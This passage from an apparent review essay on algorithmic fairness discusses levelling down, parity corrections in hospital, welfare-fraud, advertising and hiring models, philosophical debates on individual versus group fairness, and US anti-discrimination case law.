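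*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* is a partial counterexample. The study combined balanced sampling with adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second model can infer the patient's sex from the first model's output or internal features. This reduced the excess of false alarms among women and preserved overall performance, but the gap in true positive rates widened because the rate rose more for men than for women. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* found a similar conflict among women from different ethnic groups. Adjusting the cut-offs narrowed the range of false negative rates by 3.6 percent but widened the range of false positive rates by 9.8 percent.

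These newer results are mostly averages, for everyone or for each group, so they do not show whether two patients in the same group changed places. That is typical of the field. Every study covered by the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* assessed fairness between groups, which, according to the review, may overlook inequities within them.

### Levelling down

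Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a natural result of how developers pursue parity. Parity requires equal rates but does not set their level, so developers usually pick the most accurate model whose rates are equal enough. Changing decisions the model was unsure about in both groups equalizes the rates with the least loss of accuracy. This raises the rate in the disadvantaged group and lowers it in the other, even if lowering it helps nobody in the disadvantaged group.

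Their example is a system that screens patients for lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose there are 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, and 100 in each group will develop cancer. The figures are invented:

| Policy | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Healthy people called in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80 | 60 | 200 |
| Lower cut-off for Black patients | 80 | 70 | 280 |
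| The same, with a higher cut-off for white patients | 70 | 70 | 240 |
| Much lower cut-off for Black patients only | 80 | 80 | 440 |

The third policy satisfies equal opportunity but finds no more cancers in total than the original system. Compared with the second policy, it misses ten more cancers among white patients and finds no more among Black patients. The only people who gain are 40 healthy white patients who avoid a needless check.

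The fourth policy also satisfies equal opportunity. But if a missed cancer and a needless check each count as one error, the fourth policy makes 480 errors and the third makes 300. A developer who maximizes accuracy would therefore choose the third policy over the fourth, even though it misses more cancers. If a missed cancer is as bad as ten needless checks, the second policy is the best of the four, although it leaves a gap between the groups.

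None of these policies changes how patients are ranked within their group. The ten white patients who lose out under the third policy had the lowest scores among the white patients whose cancers the system used to catch. Their complaint is that their loss does not help Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits. In both, the code achieved parity by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They acknowledge that this alone does not prove levelling down, since lowering the other group's rate might have been necessary. They then showed on the Adult data that raising women's rate of favorable predictions without lowering men's could also produce statistical parity, although accuracy fell more.

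Levelling down is harder to avoid with equalized odds. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that adjusting cut-offs to satisfy it worsened results by a similar amount in every subgroup. The adjusted results can be no better than what the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

Philosophers have long debated the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, then a change that narrows a gap by making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in one respect, which many people find absurd. Most egalitarians reply that they also care about welfare, so they can judge such a change to be worse overall. The objection is therefore strongest against treating the gap as the only thing that matters. Developers often treat it that way when they report only the difference between two groups' rates.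 That difference is zero whether a hospital finds 80 cancers in each group or 70.

Levelling down can also serve a purpose. A county in Oregon once stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority, to press for a better one. They contrast such tactics with the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. When a fairness toolkit lowers one group's rate, the reduction is not part of a strategy to bring about improvement.

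### Minimum standards and the worst-off group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum, such as requiring the hospital to find at least 70 percent of cancers in every group. The second policy in the table meets this standard, so the hospital does not need to make the system worse for white patients.

But the minimum is not enough by itself, because the third policy also meets it and makes fewer errors than the second if all errors count equally (300 instead of 330). The developer also has to give missed cancers a realistic weight.

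Another approach is to judge a model by how well it works for the worst-off group. Zietlow and colleagues generated artificial training images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. With four groups, defined by sex and by whether the photograph had the feature in question, accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent.

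In a comparison of only two groups with fewer training images, both figures rose slightly, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was more accurate for the worst-off group.

In the X-ray study, methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than training on equal numbers of images from each group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) therefore evaluates each method on both the gap between groups and any loss in performance.

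Minimum standards also can't avoid losses where places are limited. The employer with eight jobs can't hire two more people from B without hiring two fewer from A. This transfer between groups may or may not be justified, but it isn't levelling down. Like parity, a minimum rate doesn't determine which members of a group get the places.

### Amsterdam's welfare check

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Being selected is bad for applicants, because investigators can demand their bank statements or visit their homes. Journalists obtained several versions of the model and its results for different groups, and published their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased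 welfare fraud algorithm*.

The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, but not sex or nationality. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
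| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

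To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that merited investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among cases that did not. This nearly eliminated the gap the city was targeting. However, the gap in the last measure grew, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, to the parents' disadvantage.

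In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

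The pilot does not show that reweighting caused the reversal. The city did not publish results for the original model on the same applications, and the cut-off was probably too low. Chance may also have contributed. If half the applicants were women and half were men, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, the 22 percent difference would be 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so it is unclear how the city compared the caseworkers' performance with the model's.

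Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might help migrants overall but leave migrant women worse off. Outsiders can't check this because the city shared results for only one characteristic at a time. They also can't tell from these results whether the correction reversed the order of any two non-Western applicants. There is reason to suspect it did, because Smart Check was group-blind and could change the groups' rates only through features that partly revealed nationality.

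### Online ads and hiring audits

Meta's system for delivering ads is another parity correction in use. Under a legal settlement, the company adjusts who sees ads for opportunities such as housing, so that the actual audience better matches the eligible one. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's metrics allow this because they don't require total views to stay the same. This is good evidence that levelling down can occur outside the laboratory, though it does not show which members of each group stopped seeing the ads.

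Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results (Tierney, *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, 2023). An independent auditor must assess possible disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law*, 2023).

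Under the final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), the summary must describe the data and give the number of applicants, including those whose sex or race is unknown. For each category, it must also give the selection rate and the impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any category. If the tool produces scores, the share of people who score above the median replaces the selection rate. Auditors must also report results for combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, but may leave out categories that make up less than 2 percent of the data. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio.

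Such a summary can reveal two of the harms discussed earlier. The combined categories would show gaps that parity by race and by sex separately can hide. Employers must also publish the selection rates as well as the ratios, so a reader could notice if every group's rate had fallen since the previous audit, although a lack of vacancies would cause the same drop.

As in the example with twenty applicants, selection rates can't show whether applicants were ranked in reverse order or whether choices between similar people were arbitrary. The audit does not cover how well anyone would do the job, so it can't even test for equal opportunity.

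### Why the field evidence is thin

There is very little evidence from systems in use about how parity affects people within groups. The results from Amsterdam and from Meta's ads concern rates for whole groups or total views, and the New York audits don't compare a tool with and without a parity correction. The evidence about how people are ranked within groups comes from theory, benchmarks and hospital records. Even the hospital studies tested models on past patients whose care did not depend on the predictions.

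Organizations rarely learn what would have happened to the people they turned down. An employer can see how its recruits perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed. Amsterdam could investigate the people its model flagged and count those flagged wrongly, but to know how many cases the model missed, it would also have had to investigate people the model had cleared. Without this information, researchers can't tell whether a correction that changed the order of two applicants put the better one first.

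They could still count the decisions that moved in the wrong direction, as Kim and colleagues did on benchmark data. The count requires individual records but not outcomes. Privacy law kept Amsterdam from sharing such records with the journalists, but the city ran other analyses for them on its own computers and released the totals. It could have produced this count the same way.

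## Moral and legal arguments about groups and individuals

Counting the people who change places, as Amsterdam could have done, does not show whether a correction has wronged anyone. Most of the philosophical debate concerns people like the group A applicant in the twenty-applicant example, who scores 70 and is rejected under statistical parity while a group B applicant who scores 50 is hired. But the arguments also matter for B's best applicant, who can lose out to a weaker member of B if the employer chooses carelessly.

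### Whether the two kinds of fairness rest on different principles

Suppose an employer corrects a hiring model that favors men, and a man who loses an interview as a result points to women with similar qualifications who got one. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, although researchers usually describe such cases as a conflict between them and look for a compromise. Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, Aristotle's rule that like cases deserve like treatment, and group fairness on egalitarianism. But consistency alone doesn't determine which cases are alike. The man's case is like the women's only if sex is left out of the comparison, and leaving it out requires a justification.

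Binns finds the justification in egalitarian theory. One prominent version, luck egalitarianism, holds that inequalities are unjust when they come from circumstances people could not control, but not when they come from free choices. A designer can build this into a similarity metric. For example, an admissions panel might conclude that hardship lowers a disadvantaged group's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It would then treat a member of that group who scored 1500 as similar to someone from another group who scored 1600.

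For each explanation of the gap between groups, Binns finds both an individual measure and a group measure that fit:

| Cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Similarity of raw scores | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity of adjusted scores | Statistical parity |

On this view, raw similarity conflicts with statistical parity because they rest on different assumptions about what causes differences between groups. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason, as calibration and equal false positive rates did in the COMPAS dispute.

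In the example of the twenty applicants, if the employer believes that disadvantage lowered every score in B by 25 points, it can add 25 points to each and then apply one cut-off to everybody. This selects the top four from each group, as the best version of parity does. The applicant in A who scored 70 can complain only by disputing the adjustment, because the applicant in B who scored 50 now has an adjusted score of 75.

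However, adding the same number to every score in B leaves their order unchanged, so hiring B's bottom four is wrong whether the employer trusts the raw or the adjusted scores. Binns's argument removes much of the conflict between groups, but it does not justify choosing lower-scoring members of a group over higher-scoring ones.

A luck egalitarian might still want some reversals. Suppose B's applicant with 45 worked nights to pay for school, while the one with 50 had private tutors. The applicant with 45 may then deserve the higher rank, and an unlucky member of A may deserve extra points. Statistical parity ignores both possibilities because it treats group membership as a stand-in for bad luck. A correction based on people's actual circumstances could change the order within both groups for a good reason, whereas the group-blind rules discussed earlier change it according to how typical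 of a group someone looks.

Binns considers cases where injustice explains nearly all of a gap or nearly none of it, but many real gaps probably have mixed causes. If disadvantage explains 12.5 points of the gap in the hiring example, a single cut-off on the adjusted scores selects five people from A and three from B. The raw cut-off (six and two) and statistical parity (four and four) are then both wrong. The whole reconciliation therefore depends on agreeing on the causes, which Binns acknowledges is hard, both empirically and politically.

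Hertweck, Heitz and Loi observe that researchers often proposed fairness criteria with only a loose link to moral philosophy, and that others connected the criteria to egalitarianism afterwards. This supports Binns's complaint that people apply the criteria bluntly, and is a reason not to treat any of them as a precise statement of what egalitarians want.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) makes a related distinction between using a measure to assess decisions and imposing it as a constraint. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Equal hiring rates may be reasonable evidence of fair treatment when nobody is aiming for them, but an employer who is required to produce them can do so by hiring the bottom four from group B.

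### Judging each case on its own facts

People who object to group-based rules may have another ideal in mind, that decision-makers should judge each person individually rather than generalise from others. Binns calls this individual justice and traces it to a different remark of Aristotle's, that general rules cannot deal correctly with some human affairs. People often appeal to this ideal when they call for officials to use discretion.

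Individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly, does not provide individual justice. The model still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, based on outcomes for earlier people with those features. Binns argues that it is in effect generalising about very small groups. If half of the applicants who score 50 would do the job well, a rule that uses only the score cannot identify which half. A human reviewer who learns something outside the record might be able to. But reviewers differ from one another, so more individual justice can make decisions less consistent.

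This undercuts the claim that individual fairness respects persons while group fairness respects only statistics. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari also weaken the contrast, by stating a group requirement as a claim that individuals can make. On their principle, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. If the only justifying feature is whether someone would do the job well, the principle comes close to equal opportunity, and a capable member of B can demand the same prospects as a capable member of A. But these prospects are averages, so the principle still allows B's best applicant to lose out to a weaker one.

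### Two beliefs about the data

Whether the employer should adjust B's scores depends on what it believes about them. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge (the construct space), such as a student's determination, from the available measurements (the observed space), such as answers to a questionnaire. Since nobody can observe the construct space, designers have to assume how the two are related.

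One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that some mapping from the construct space to the observed space distorts the distances between people by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, such as 0.01. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, so differences between their measurements reflect bias.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of police who are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of each group reoffends and the police catch 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 40 percent in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 40 and 20 percent, so two defendants who are equally likely to reoffend, one from each group, may have risk scores of 40 and 20.

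Courts that disagree about how similar these two defendants are can both sincerely claim to treat similar people similarly. A court that trusts the records puts the defendants 0.2 apart, and under the Lipschitz condition their chances of detention can then differ by up to 20 percentage points. A court that believes the groups are equal can set the distance to zero, and must then give both defendants the same chance of detention.

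Friedler and colleagues conclude that the choice of method must depend on what one believes about the data and the groups. If the data are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and enforcing parity between groups is not. If the groups are really equal and the data are distorted, treating similar records similarly carries the distortion into the decisions, and enforcing parity is the better correction.

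Equal error rates fit awkwardly into this scheme. Binns lists them among the measures that suit a belief in unjust structures, but they depend on the recorded outcomes being accurate. If a court detains a defendant who would have reoffended without being caught, the detention counts as a false positive. Equalising such errors can leave the bias in the arrest data uncorrected.

Neither belief determines how members of a group rank against each other. Even if B's true abilities are distributed like A's, B's highest scorer may not be its most able member. To justify matching by rank, one also has to believe that the measurements distort comparisons between groups but not within them. Kim and colleagues assumed this, but the assumption fails if an obstacle affected only some members of a group.

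### Correcting the data

A more recent proposal corrects the data instead of the decisions. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) imagine a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which a protected attribute such as race has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. In their credit example, group membership affects debt, the amount of credit and repayment in the real world but not in the imagined one. Age affects all three in both worlds.

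If features and outcomes are both independent of group membership, so is any prediction made from the features. Such a prediction satisfies statistical parity, and because predictions and outcomes are jointly independent of the group, it also satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions, and the imagined world has them by construction. Individual fairness also holds if one judges similarity by the corrected features.

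Leininger and colleagues approximate this world with two existing methods, fairadapt and warping. Roughly, each method replaces a person's features with the values at the same rank in the other group's distribution, accounting for how the features affect one another. If a Black applicant's debt is at the 70th percentile for Black applicants, the correction replaces it with the debt at the 70th percentile for white applicants.

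They tested the methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black ones. The table gives the gaps between the two groups in percentage points for models trained and tested on each version of the data:

| Measure | Original data | fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval rate | 19.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
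| False positive rate | 16.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| False negative rate | 17.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of predicted approvals that were correct | 10.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The AUC barely changed, at 0.716 on the original data and 0.712 and 0.713 on the corrected data.

These results show that the methods remove the group differences they were built to remove, but not that the corrected data are right, because the researchers also corrected the test data, including the outcomes. A model that predicts the corrected approvals well is predicting hypothetical decisions that nobody can observe. The outcome was also the lender's decision rather than repayment, so the experiment does not show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid.

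The moral argument depends on the assumptions. Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of race on the outcome as unjust, although they note that one could permit some of them. They also assume that their causal diagram is correct and that no hidden factor distorts it. In the mortgage data, they treat age and gender as unaffected by race and do not correct for gender, so gaps between Black women and other applicants could remain. Someone who believes that part of the gap reflects legitimate differences would reject the corrected data, and the old conflict would return.

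The correction can also change the order within a group. Warping keeps each person's rank on every feature it alters, but a decision usually combines several features. Suppose a lender adds up points for income and savings, and two Black applicants have these scores:

| Applicant | Before: income + savings | After: income + savings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 + 10 = 50 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| Second | 30 + 18 = 48 | 40 + 36 = 76 |

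The correction preserves the two applicants' order on income and on savings, but it reverses the order of their totals because it stretches savings more. On the causal view, this reversal is a repair, since discrimination held down savings more than income. Whether that is right depends on whether the causal diagram is correct and whether discrimination affected everyone at the same rank equally.

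### Whether similar treatment defines fairness

Fleisher uses the example of two universities to argue that similar treatment can hardly be the whole of fairness if beliefs about injustice determine who counts as similar. One university trains a model on its committee's past decisions, and the model learns to rate white applicants higher. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. It treats a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. Each university could satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric, and only a prior moral judgment can determine which metric is acceptable.

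A metric learned from many people's judgments can still be biased, because averaging cancels out random mistakes but preserves any prejudice the judges share. Fleisher therefore recommends checking such metrics against group statistics, which can reveal a bias that nobody notices in individual comparisons.

Defenders of the metric do best to concede that it contains moral judgments and argue that it is a way to apply them. Once a university has decided how to compare applicants, it can use the Lipschitz condition to find cases where its model departs from that decision. Fleisher accepts that the condition is useful for this purpose, but not that it defines fairness. Group parity also requires prior judgments about which groups matter and which rate to equalise, so this objection is no reason to prefer it.

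Fleisher's other main argument used the example, described earlier, of a college that rejects everybody. A defender can answer that fairness concerns how people fare compared with others, and that the rejected applicants suffer a different kind of wrong. Ben-David and colleagues hold that fairness notions should be based on comparisons. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe a similar case in which a judge denies every defendant parole whatever the facts. They classify this as a non-comparative injustice, because the judge denies each defendant something they are owed regardless of how the others are treated.

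Fleisher replies that an applicant who called the college unfair would not be misusing the word, and that fairness plausibly requires treatment that one can justify to the person affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats the choice between "fairness" and "justice" as a matter of terminology, which seems right. Whatever one calls the wrong, neither the Lipschitz condition nor statistical parity rules it out, because the judge grants parole to no one in any group. Neither condition rules out levelling down, for the same reason.

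Fleisher also argues that some metrics cannot exist. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science prizes. Both have an SAT score of 1300. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee still can't decide. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Claire is as far away after the retake as before it, because both distances equal Bridget's. But Claire's higher score must have moved her closer, which is a contradiction.

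This argument is weaker than the others. The committee can be undecided even if the distances are not exactly equal. It could put Bridget at 0.30, the original Claire at 0.31 and the improved Claire at 0.30, and consider a difference of 0.01 too small to decide anything. The Lipschitz condition requires only an estimate of how alike two people are, not a judgment about which of them is better. These numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as are most numbers used in admissions.

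Fleisher does not recommend abandoning individual fairness, since a clear violation is evidence that something has gone wrong. Fleisher would like designers to check measures of both individual and group fairness as standard.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes the group measures instead. Hedden looks for a prediction method that is clearly fair and asks which criteria it violates. In the example, each person in a population receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The method uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

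Room A contains twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels indicate, ten people in each room get heads. Even so, most of the rates differ:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
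| Heads predictions that were correct | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that were wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the method violates the other ten criteria Hedden considers. Since it does not treat anybody worse because of their room, none of those ten can be necessary for fairness. The rooms differ on these criteria because room B has more unclear cases, with coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5. Equal base rates resolve the conflict in the causal proposal, but they do not help here.

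Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that the coin example is valid but deny that practitioners can learn much from it. Hertweck (2023) explains in *People are not coins* that each label describes one coin, and somebody could check it by tossing that coin a thousand times. A machine learning model, by contrast, predicts what one person will do from data about many others. Such predictions may carry additional obligations, possibly including equal error rates.

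Hedden partly anticipates this by extending the argument to loan defaults or reoffending, supposing that an algorithm gives everyone their true probability and people then go into rooms at random. But this version still assumes that each score is as accurate as a coin's label, and real scores are not. A bank may predict badly for one group because it collected less information about that group. It could often improve those predictions, whereas nobody can make a coin labelled 0.6 easier to predict. Unequal error rates in a real system are therefore a reason to investigate, and Hedden grants that they may be evidence of unfairness.

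Calibration also protects individuals less than Hedden's acceptance of it might suggest. He says it is probably not sufficient for fairness, and the earlier case of a model that gives all members of a subgroup the same score supports that.

Hedden's argument concerns predictions, not decisions. Hedden suggests that when a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, the remedy may be something other than changing the prediction, such as criminal justice reform, reparations or different risk thresholds for different groups. Someone can therefore accept the argument about the coins and still favor separate thresholds.

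### Accepting a cost to correct an injustice

Separate cut-offs disadvantage some people, such as the applicant in A with 70. Wu and colleagues review two reasons for accepting this. The data may be biased against a group, in which case a different threshold brings decisions closer to people's real merits. Or the institution may have another legitimate goal, such as wider access to education. If the scores in B are too low, the applicant with 70 was never really ahead. If the goal is diversity, the applicant was ahead and loses out for the sake of a public benefit, which needs a stronger defence.

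Fazelpour and Lipton warn against assuming that a disparity between groups shows how to correct it. Some rates might be equal in a just world, but it doesn't follow that forcing them to be equal would make this world more just. They compare this inference to the argument that because a just society would ignore race, ours should end affirmative action now. They recommend finding out what caused a disparity, who has a responsibility to correct it, and what a proposed correction would do. Binns gives the example of a bank whose clerks gave men more time to repay. That bank caused part of the gap in its own records, so it has a clearer duty to adjust women's records than a bank whose records reflect a gap caused elsewhere.

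Losses within the disadvantaged group are harder to defend, because they fall on people the correction is supposed to help. The strongest argument for accepting them is that members of the group can be much more likely to gain than to lose. When Kim and colleagues tested a parity-trained network on the Adult data, 350 members of the disadvantaged group gained a favorable prediction and 13 lost one. If these had been job offers, anyone in the group who did not know their own record would have chosen the parity rule, because they would have been about 27 times as likely to gain an offer as to lose one.

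That is a serious argument when the only alternative is to leave the gap as it is. It fails if the employer could have helped the 350 without harming the 13, which separate cut-offs generally allow. It is also a weak answer to the 13, who can reply that other people's gains do not compensate them. The US Supreme Court has accepted a very similar reply.

### Individuals and groups in US employment law

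Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It prohibits disparate treatment, or treating someone differently because of one of these traits. It also prohibits disparate impact, which occurs when an employer uses a practice that disproportionately excludes a group and cannot justify it as job-related. Wu and colleagues link group fairness to disparate impact and violations of individual fairness to disparate treatment. This is a useful first approximation, but the Supreme Court has read both parts of the law as protecting individuals.

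*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned four Black state employees who were provisional supervisors and failed a written test they had to pass to keep the position. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54 percent passed, compared with 80 percent of the 259 white candidates. The state then chose from those who had passed, promoting 23 percent of all the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of all the white candidates. It argued that this final result, or "bottom line", answered any charge of discrimination.

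The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects each employee's opportunity to compete, so an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory barrier by treating other members of the same group well. The state could still defend the test by showing it was job-related. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that disparate impact is by nature a claim about groups, and that a plaintiff who proves it with group figures should not be able to ignore the final figures. He also feared that employers would drop tests and hire by quota, which would be unfair to individuals of every race.

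*Teal* is the closest the Court has come to addressing within-group fairness, but it protects people less than its language about individuals suggests. The four employees had a case only because the pass rates differed by race. If the test had passed 80 percent of both groups but failed the ablest Black candidates and passed the weakest, there would have been no disparate impact at any stage, and the employees would have had no disparate-impact claim. An employer who deliberately chose weak Black candidates, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy, could face a claim of disparate treatment, but one who did so carelessly probably would not.

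The ruling also applies more easily to a sequence of separate tests than to a single model. Powell pointed out that an employer could avoid it by combining the test result with other factors in one overall decision, as machine learning models routinely do. Congress amended the law in 1991 to require plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity, unless they show that the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis.

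*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) concerned a rule that openly used group membership. The department required women to pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women on average live longer and so draw their pensions for more years. Although this generalisation was true, the Court held that the rule violated Title VII, since many women do not live as long as the average man and would have paid more without drawing their pensions for longer.

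Women's higher contributions had, in a sense, served parity, because they brought what each sex received as a group closer to what it had paid in. Equal contributions favour women on average, but the Court noted that men could not successfully challenge them on that ground. The ruling does not require individual justice in Binns's sense. A pension fund has to generalise about how long people live, and the Court only prevented this one from generalising by sex.

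In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman alleged that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her, in favor of gay colleagues. Lower courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce additional evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects any individual and sets the same standard for everybody. The Court did not decide whether the department had discriminated. Under this ruling, an applicant in A who loses a job because hiring software applies a separate cut-off to each group can sue on the same terms as an applicant in B.

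### How the law pushes designers towards group-blind rules

Separate cut-offs by race or sex in hiring tests are illegal in the United States. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported scores on its aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group, a practice known as race norming. This is close to matching by rank, and it keeps everyone's order within their group. Congress banned race norming in 1991, when it barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bars lenders from basing credit decisions on race or sex. In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

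In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

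Together these rules make it risky to use group membership when deciding about people, and less risky to consider groups when designing the procedure. A developer who wants to narrow a gap between groups will therefore tend to use membership in training and remove it from the final model. Courts have not settled how far this is lawful, since a model trained to favor one race might count as disparate treatment even if race is not one of its inputs. The 1991 amendments also encourage employers to search through many group-blind models for one with a smaller gap, because an employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

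Banning the use of protected attributes can have perverse results for people within groups. As earlier sections explained, a blind rule that enforces parity generally has to reorder people within groups, while separate cut-offs do not. In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the computer scientist Sharad Goel warned more generally that such a ban can harm the groups it is meant to protect. But a ban also protects the applicant in A, prevents officials from using race for worse purposes, and saves courts from deciding how many points a group's disadvantage is worth.

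Federal policy has since moved against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and to give low priority to enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close by the end of September all pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its credit rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against practices with discriminatory effects in programs it funds. Private citizens had been unable to sue under those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the repeal removed the main way of enforcing them.

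An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so employees can still bring their own cases. Some states have added protections, such as an Illinois law in force since January 2026 that forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Still, the change in federal enforcement has lowered an employer's legal risk from leaving a gap alone, while the risk from closing it with a group-aware rule is the same or higher.

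Employers who still want to narrow their gaps must rely mostly on group-blind methods, and the people those methods harm have little legal recourse. The experienced short-haired woman in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues would struggle to show disparate impact, because the rule raised women's hiring rate to slightly above men's. Disparate treatment would also be hard to prove, since the rule did not use her sex and treated short-haired men the same way. Her best argument might be that hair length is irrelevant to the job, but Title VII does not require employers to use job-related criteria when choosing among women.
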